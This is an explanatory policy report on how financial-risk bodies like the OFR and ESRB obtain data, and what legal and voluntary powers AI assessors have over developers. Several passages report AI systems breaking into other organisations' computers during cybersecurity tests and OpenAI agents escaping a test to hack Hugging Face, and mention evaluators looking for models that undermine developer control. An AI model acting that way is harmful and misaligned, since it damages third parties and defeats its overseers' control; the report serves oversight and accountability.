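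*U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026) reports that the office's staff fell from 210 to 152 in the 2018 financial year, and that it cut another 40 positions soon afterwards. Its budget fell from a peak of $94.9 million in 2016 to $75.9 million in 2018. Forty employees learned on 8 August 2018 that they would lose their jobs, according to Competition Policy International's *Trump administration shrinks finance watchdog*. A Treasury spokesman said the department wanted a more efficient office with "a stronger workforce and culture", according to Mortgage Professional America's *The Office of Financial Research was created*.

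The OFR did have a problem with its culture. In a 2017 staff survey obtained by American Banker, only 27.7 percent of respondents at the OFR were satisfied with the policies and practices of senior leaders, compared with 42.9 percent across the Treasury. Fewer than four in ten thought the OFR had succeeded in its mission. But consultants from Charles River Associates who had studied the office traced part of the trouble to weak political support since its creation, which staff cuts were unlikely to fix.

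The CFPB, which the Dodd-Frank Act also created, had fierce opponents but also a well-known champion in Elizabeth Warren. "CFPB has a patron — and OFR is an orphan," the policy analyst Edward Mills told American Banker.

Phelan also refocused the OFR on serving FSOC, which the Treasury Secretary chairs, and its member agencies. This mission was narrower than the one Senator Jeff Merkley described in 2014, which was to give Congress and the public an independent assessment of the risks they faced.

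### From near-abolition to a staff of 72

The OFR grew again under President Biden. The figures below come from its 2027 budget paper and are for financial years, which end on 30 September. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents, which measure paid work over the whole year.

| Financial year | Staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 111 | $70.5 million |
| 2022 | 119 | $76.7 million |
| 2023 | 134 | $98.9 million |
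| 2024 | 162 | $119.1 million |
| 2025 | 189 | $100.5 million |
| 2026 (estimate) | 72 | $85.5 million |
| 2027 (estimate) | 72 | $62.0 million |

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have come close to abolishing the OFR. It would have capped the yearly fees that pay for both FSOC and the OFR at FSOC's average budget over the previous three years, about $16 million. The two bodies expected to spend $136 million that year. The Treasury could have given FSOC all $16 million and left the OFR with nothing. Money above the cap would have gone to the government's general fund, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the measure would reduce the deficit by $292 million over ten years.

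The bill's sponsors probably chose a cap rather than abolition because of the Senate's rules. A budget bill of this type can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule excludes provisions whose budgetary effects are merely incidental to another aim. The Senate parliamentarian advised that the cap broke this rule, and the final law left the cap out.

The Treasury could cut the OFR's staff without Congress. The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification FY 2026* sets out a plan to reduce staff from 196 to 72 and buy less data and technology, keeping enough for "the minimum statutory requirements of the Office". The Treasury offered employees several months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. Kutler writes that the OFR had 205 employees in January 2025 and 109 by the end of September, a drop that the table's figure of 189 for that year does not show.

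Lawsuits delayed the layoffs several times. On 2 March 2026 the Treasury told the remaining staff that it would abolish "a significant number of positions", according to Government Executive. CFO Brew's *Treasury plans staff cuts at office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026) reported that the layoffs would take effect by 15 May. Lincoln Foran, then serving as director, had recently joined the OFR. At a staff meeting, he tried to show sympathy by mentioning that his father had worked at Bear Stearns, an investment bank that failed in 2008.

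The CFPB fared better in court. In June 2026 a federal appeals court stopped the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the bureau's workforce (Berry 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*).

Nearly all of the further $23.5 million reduction in the 2027 budget comes from the end of one-off costs such as severance pay. The lasting change is a smaller staff. Spending on pay and benefits falls from $57.7 million in 2025 to $23.9 million in 2027, while all other spending falls only from $42.8 million to $38.1 million. The OFR has also closed the Joint Analysis Data Environment, the shared system it launched for FSOC's agencies in 2023.

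The OFR told employees that the Treasury's decision to shrink its budget made the layoffs necessary. A shortage of money did not force the cuts. The office finished the 2025 financial year with $74.2 million in hand, although it had collected part of this early to pay for the next year. A smaller office needs smaller fees, so the savings go mainly to large banks, from which the OFR expects to collect $52.0 million in 2027, down from $94.2 million in 2025.

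In late 2026 the OFR still had its legal powers. It had kept publishing analysis during the year, including *Calm Markets and Underlying Risks* (2026) in March and its repo finding in August. But in June its *Press Releases* page showed nothing newer than November 2025. A current and a former employee told Government Executive that the data team had shrunk to just a few people. The outlet also reported that the administration had worked to limit what the office published. The Treasury did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

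Representative Bill Foster introduced the Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act in January 2026 to set minimum budgets and staffing. The bill would guarantee the OFR at least $124.6 million a year, rising with employment costs, according to Congress.wiki. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

### Is the OFR worth its cost?

Republicans had been trying to abolish the OFR for years before 2025. The House voted to do so in 2017, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced bills in 2019, 2021 and 2023. They mainly argue that the office duplicates others' work. The Congressional Research Service's list of outputs largely supports them on research and annual reports. The SEC also has an economics division, with a risk office it set up in 2014 partly to support its work with FSOC.

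Cruz also objected to the lack of control over the OFR's fees. Most Treasury offices have to ask Congress for money. The usual reason for exempting a financial regulator is to prevent politicians from punishing it for its decisions, but that reason is weaker for the OFR, which regulates nobody. Between 2021 and 2024 the OFR's spending rose by 69 percent without a vote in Congress. Large banks paid for this, while hedge funds, whose borrowing is one of the OFR's main concerns, paid no fee.

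Risk.net's *Saved by the Byrd?* called the OFR "the premier data-grabber" and wrote that the financial world disliked this. Reporting repo has modest costs for a large dealer, but firms also have to trust the office with data on their trades. Kutler mentions allegations that the OFR exceeded its authority and exposed data to privacy and cyber risks, and replies that it "never experienced a data breach". Reports that Chinese hackers broke into the office in 2024 cast doubt on that, although nobody has shown that they took firms' data.

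In June 2025, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, who had both chaired the Federal Reserve, joined about fifty other people from government, universities and business in a letter to Congress defending the OFR. They argued that weakening the office would be a mistake because crises are so costly and recoveries so slow. The OFR spent $119 million in its most expensive recent year, so it would pay for itself if it made even a small contribution to preventing a crisis, but nobody can show that it has done so.

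Feldberg, who helped write the letter, argues that the OFR is well placed to study new markets because it has data but does not regulate. Private credit is a $2 trillion market by his figure and is growing by 20 percent a year, and the OFR, FSOC and the Federal Reserve have all reported that they lack the data to understand it fully. He also points to the GENIUS Act, the 2025 law on stablecoins, which requires the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to send the OFR annual reports on the risks of stablecoins, including confidential data. Congress gave the OFR this new work in the same summer that the House tried to eliminate its funding.

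Some overlap between agencies can be useful. The Congressional Research Service notes that a wider range of views among regulators might reduce groupthink and help them spot new threats. The OFR, which has no supervisory decisions to defend, can add a different view if the Treasury lets it publish.

Both sides have interests at stake. Berner signed the letter, and the banks that would save on fees are among the firms the OFR studies. On the evidence, the critics are right about much of the OFR's published output but wrong about bilateral repo. Moving the repo collection to the Federal Reserve would probably require an act of Congress.

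The data centre drops from 29 staff to 10, a cut of about two-thirds, while the research centre drops from 40 to 24, a cut of two-fifths. These cuts do not follow the critics' argument. If duplicated research were the problem, one would expect the Treasury to protect the data centre.

### Why the ESRB is harder to cut

No finance minister could cut the ESRB in this way. The EU treaties protect its host, the European Central Bank, from government instructions. The European Parliament and the Council would have to change the ESRB's founding regulation to abolish it. The central bank governors on its board also give it influential supporters in every member state.

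The drawback of this protection is that the ESRB depends on the central bankers whose policies it assesses. The ESRB would also be in a weak position if the European Central Bank decided it needed the secretariat's staff for its own work.

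## What can bodies that assess AI demand from developers today?

Most bodies that assess AI cannot demand anything from developers. The main exception is the European Commission. Since August 2026, it has been able to order companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to hand over information, and to fine them if they refuse. California requires certain reports from the largest developers, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Other assessors depend on what developers publish or agree to share, though evaluators allowed to work inside the companies published some revealing findings in 2026.

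### Bodies that can only ask

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They work from existing research. They can ask a company for unpublished test results, but the company does not have to provide them.

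The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary of existing research, without recommending particular policies. The founding resolution gives the panel no right to companies' data. Both bodies are therefore weaker than the ESRB, which is at least entitled to other authorities' data. If a developer's models misbehaved while its own staff were using them, neither body would know unless somebody disclosed it.

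Two government institutes test models themselves. The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the US Commerce Department. Neither has a legal power to demand a model, so they rely on agreements with developers, which often give them access before a model's release. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, that it had worked with both. It said it had also given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved partway through development) and the versions it was about to release.

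The British institute depends on developers' goodwill but has still published results that are awkward for them. It reported unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 during a cybersecurity test, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But a test only shows how a model behaves in that test. To learn what happened in training, or how the model behaves when the developer's staff use it, an institute needs internal records, and the developer decides whether to share those too.

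### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". In this law the phrase means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause to health, safety, security or society, rather than a risk to the financial system. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

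Suppose the Commission doubts that a developer has properly tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It can proceed as follows:

1. Under Article 91, it requests the documents the Act requires the developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check that the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose and a deadline.
2. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can demand technical access to the model, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work.
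3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that ignores a request, gives false or incomplete answers or refuses access risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can impose the fine itself, whereas the OFR has to ask a court to enforce its subpoenas. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

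These powers were four months old in early December 2026. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, to delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

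The Commission also receives some evidence without having to demand it, under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Signatories promise to send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model with systemic risk. They may redact these documents only where national security law requires it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act and show in another way that they do.

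The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act are weakest for models that a developer keeps to itself. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market, and its preamble leaves out some that a company uses purely for internal processes. A developer might use its most capable model for months to speed up its own research before offering it to anyone. It is unclear how much the Commission could demand to know about the model during that time.

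Under Article 78, officials must protect trade secrets, ask only for strictly necessary data and delete it when they no longer need it. The public may therefore learn the Commission's conclusions without seeing the test results behind them, much as with the OFR's repo findings.

### How the EU's scientific panel can prompt a request

The AI Act also set up a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. The panel cannot give developers orders, but it can ask the Commission to act.

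Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has to set out the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then request information or have the model tested.

The panel needs some evidence to justify an alert, but the best evidence may be inside the company. The second route, under Article 91, lets the panel ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, if the information is necessary for the panel's work and the request is proportionate.

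In both cases the Commission "may" act but does not have to. By contrast, authorities must give the ESRB the data it asks for once it has justified its request.

### State reporting laws and a federal duty that did not last

The US federal government required some AI developers to report to it for less than fifteen months. On 30 October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplies for national defence. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to report their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

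The OFR kept its legal powers through much deeper political trouble than the AI reporting duty faced because those powers, unlike the duty, are in an act of Congress.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

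The duty to report on internal use covers some of what the EU law leaves unclear. But the California office gets a summary written by the developer, and the law gives the office no general power to demand the test results behind that summary. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for such a large company.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymous, aggregate summary of the incident reports each year. Few companies train models on this scale, so specific details will be hard to publish without identifying one of them. A table of repo lending would have the same problem if it covered only two dealers.

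New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The department regulates banks and insurers and already handles confidential data from companies.

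The federal government could challenge both state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about their safety. It has no legal powers. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

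METR also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the danger that its models could automate research. It could draw on unusual material from an earlier review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, and found the company's own case inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

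Preparing records for an outsider can reveal incidents that a developer has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

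A law like California's might not have revealed these incidents. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, and a break-in that hurt nobody would probably not qualify.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data or details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

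Two earlier pieces of work, done under less generous terms, came out soon afterwards. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's August report on the risk that its models would act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from the company but kept all their conclusions. They described the review as fairly lightweight and expected later work to be done under different terms.

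The second was a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

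METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a speed-up as small as 1.3 times or as large as 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it said this information could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

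Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

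The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public version omitted an important doubt. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

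In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. The promise followed news that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, including that the company should have time to fix problems before they became public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

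The agreements were more modest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo has the largest announced team. Six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked like contract work for OpenAI.

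Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees are subject to conditions. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system missed an incident, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance.

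Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it describes a six-week pilot in which it will examine how well the company's tests detect deception and manipulation:

- OpenAI approves the staff who take part.
- Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
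- OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the removal of non-public information.
- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing.
- Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models.

The last condition is the most restrictive. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but they have no other way to learn about an internal one. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them.

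Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

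OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. That may happen, since these are pilots. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because they were voluntary, but thought they fell short of what Altman had promised.

### Who can end the access?

The companies' commitment to outside scrutiny is political and not legally binding. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that included independent audits. The accord was voluntary, and Trump also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

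| Who asks | Who must answer | Who can publish | Who could end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report; UN panel | Nobody | The bodies themselves | They have no special access |
| British and US institutes | Developers, as far as they have agreed to | The institutes, within the agreed terms | The developer |
| European Commission, for itself or its scientific panel | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | The Commission, without trade secrets | EU lawmakers, or a court in a particular case |
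| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers above the law's thresholds | The office, in aggregate form | State lawmakers, Congress or a court |
| New York's Department of Financial Services, from 2027 | Large developers | The department | State lawmakers, Congress or a court |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, under their agreement | METR, after any redactions | Anthropic |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, within each agreed scope | The assessors, after any redactions | OpenAI |

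Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison holds for laptops and office space, but a bank cannot send its examiners away. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and social ties to the people it assesses. METR has acknowledged such ties and works in a building that also hosts some AI companies' staff.

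Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its autumn reviews. In one of them, METR suggested that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own warning threshold, so METR's staff seem willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. The objection about authority still holds, because METR can report that Anthropic has withheld evidence but cannot force the company to release it.

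The British House of Commons committee on business and science is now trying to get some of that evidence. On 27 November 2026 its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's study of the company's research. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused to provide the redacted material. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

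The refusal was dated 4 December. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He argued that the committee could be given the material even if there was a reason not to publish it, because the committee would protect it. Commons committees can formally order people in Britain to produce documents, but they have little practical means of punishing a refusal.

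The European Commission has stronger powers to demand the same evidence. It could request the material under Article 91 if it needed it to check whether Anthropic was assessing its models' risks as the AI Act requires, and it could fine the company for refusing. Anthropic would have to hand over even commercially sensitive material, which the Commission would have to keep secret.

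## Would an AI assessment body need similar legal powers?

An AI assessment body that only reviews published research can work without legal powers. If it has to report on what happens inside AI developers, someone probably needs the power to order developers to hand over certain records, especially records of safety incidents. A regulator could hold that power on the assessors' behalf, use it when a developer refuses to cooperate, and give reasons whenever it refuses a request from the assessors.

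### Who wants to copy financial institutions?

The leading American proposal of 2026 copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) rather than the OFR. FINRA is a private body, funded by the industry and supervised by the SEC, that writes and enforces rules for brokers. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) says that he suggested an AI version in April and that Google adopted the structure in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan. Bloomberg reported days later that the White House was reviewing another version, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

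Under Google's proposal, as described by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and later required for any model offered in the United States. Once testing was required, the assessment body would not need a subpoena to get evidence about a model awaiting release, because a developer that withheld evidence could not offer the model there. The body would have less leverage over a model that the developer did not plan to release. Thomas wants internal models to pass safety tests too. The White House version was vaguer, and Claims Journal (2026) reported that it was unclear what assessments it would involve or who would pay.

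The *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), which U.S. senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 10 June, would use the OFR to study AI's finances rather than its safety. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the OFR would have to order financial companies to report their loans to AI developers, chip makers, data centres and cloud providers, and their shares in them. For each loan, a company would report the borrower, size, interest rate, term and collateral. The OFR could exempt banks with less than $10 billion in assets and companies with less than $500 million at stake.

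Under the U.S. Senate bill, the director "shall use" the subpoena power against a company that fails to report, a choice that present law leaves to the director. The OFR would also have to give the unredacted data to the leaders of two congressional committees. Developers would not have to report anything. The OFR could learn what a developer owed its lenders, but not how its models behaved. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if it has not passed.

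In 2020 the law professor Hilary Allen argued for rebuilding the OFR, and she has made the case again because AI is spreading through banking (Allen, in *AI Is Transforming How We Bank*). Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, has proposed an international Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities around the world. A separate body would establish the facts about AI, much as the Dodd-Frank Act separated the OFR from FSOC. A volume on AI governance published by Microsoft examines the Financial Stability Board alongside the international bodies for civil aviation, nuclear energy and climate science.

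Other proposals are not modelled on financial bodies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for something like the Federal Aviation Administration, as a Lawfare podcast noted. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a certain size would have to take part or pay daily fines.

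*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2023 United Nations University working paper, argued that no existing institution could be "copy-pasted" and that the proposals of the time were weak on enforcement and too slow to adapt. Thomas likes FINRA but dislikes FSOC, and writes that committees of several agencies have proved cumbersome.

### The case for legal powers

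The argument for giving an AI assessment body powers like the OFR's has four steps:

1. Developers hold evidence that outsiders lack.
2. Voluntary access gives outsiders only part of that evidence, and a developer can end it.
3. Legal powers would obtain more.
4. The assessment body is the right one to hold those powers.

The evidence for the first three is fairly good, with some conditions. It is much weaker for giving the powers to the assessors themselves.

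### What outsiders got wrong about Claude

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that public estimates of the computing power behind the company's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

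Such estimates can easily go wrong. A common rule of thumb multiplies three numbers: six, the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. Developers often keep the last two secret. After Kaplan's post, the analyst Vladimir Nesov revised his guesses for Anthropic's Opus 4 models in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The rule of thumb turns his guesses into these totals:

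| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use at one time | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Calculations (6 × parameters × tokens) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |

A larger model is also trained on more text, so the parameter count affects the estimate twice. Cutting the parameter count by less than a third and halving the tokens per parameter reduces the estimate by about three-quarters. Nesov chose the new figures to fit Anthropic's statement, so they do not confirm it. Outsiders had to wait for Anthropic to correct them and still cannot check the correction, but a regulator with access to the training records could.

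Outsiders can test a released model themselves, so they depend less on developers for evidence of what it can do. They know much less about what happens before release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The company proposed to report how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report drew on similar internal evidence, including the company's tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

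Sometimes the developer doesn't have the evidence either. Anthropic did not notice one of its models' break-ins until its staff gathered transcripts for METR, and in 2008 financial firms could not add up what Lehman owed them. An order to hand over records achieves little if nobody kept them or can find them, so a law would also have to specify what developers must record.

### What developers volunteer

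In late November 2026, OpenAI published figures for its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic published its own figures within two weeks. A regulator would probably have taken longer to obtain them, since the OFR took sixteen months to finalize its proposed repo rule.

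Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss had been improving four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different collections of text, so nobody can compare their results directly. The OFR had the same problem in 2015, when dealers volunteered repo data in whatever form they kept it.

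Each company also decided what to publish and when. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar complaint about outside testing, because developers decide whether to allow it one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. The main problems so far have been redactions and refusals, as when Anthropic refused to show a House of Commons committee the evidence it had removed from METR's study. Evaluators have some protection because a developer that ended their access altogether would attract bad publicity, but this protection is weakest when the evidence would make the developer look worse than refusing access would.

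### What California's law missed

In finance, legal powers produced more data than voluntary cooperation did. Firms that volunteered gave the OFR a few days of repo data, but under its binding rule it receives daily reports from most of the bilateral market.

When OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked the company Hugging Face in 2026, California's new reporting law did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called its narrow scope a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). METR has since published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved and reasoned during the attack. So voluntary cooperation apparently produced more evidence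 about this incident than the law did.

The law was written for much larger disasters. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Kaplan's figures also reveal a gap in incident reporting. Developers have to report critical incidents only if they involve "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the law, as reproduced by CounselStack, a developer "is encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving smaller models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that threshold, so Anthropic seems to have no duty under this provision to report critical incidents involving them. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers many of these models.

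Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes, and all three state laws deal with incident reporting. Such laws list in advance the events a developer must report, so they obtain only the information that legislators foresaw needing. A general power to ask questions works better when something unexpected happens. The OFR could ask about loans in foreign currencies without waiting for Congress to name them, and the European Commission can ask a developer for any information it needs to check compliance. The general power is the more useful one to copy for AI because unexpected developments come quickly in that field.

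### Who should hold the power?

The best reason to give an AI assessment body its own power to compel data is that regulators have past decisions to defend. A regulator that has accepted a developer's safety tests may not want to look for proof that the tests were inadequate. The campaigners behind the OFR wanted an institute that could compel data itself and had no regulatory decisions to defend.

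The OFR also shows the risk of relying on legal powers alone, since the Treasury cut its staff by more than 60 percent while leaving those powers intact. Thomas argues that no American agency can now escape this kind of pressure, because the President can remove the heads of independent agencies at will after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. He would instead rely on a private board whose members only the board itself could dismiss. Independent members would hold a majority, as they do at FINRA, where 12 public governors sit with 10 from the industry.

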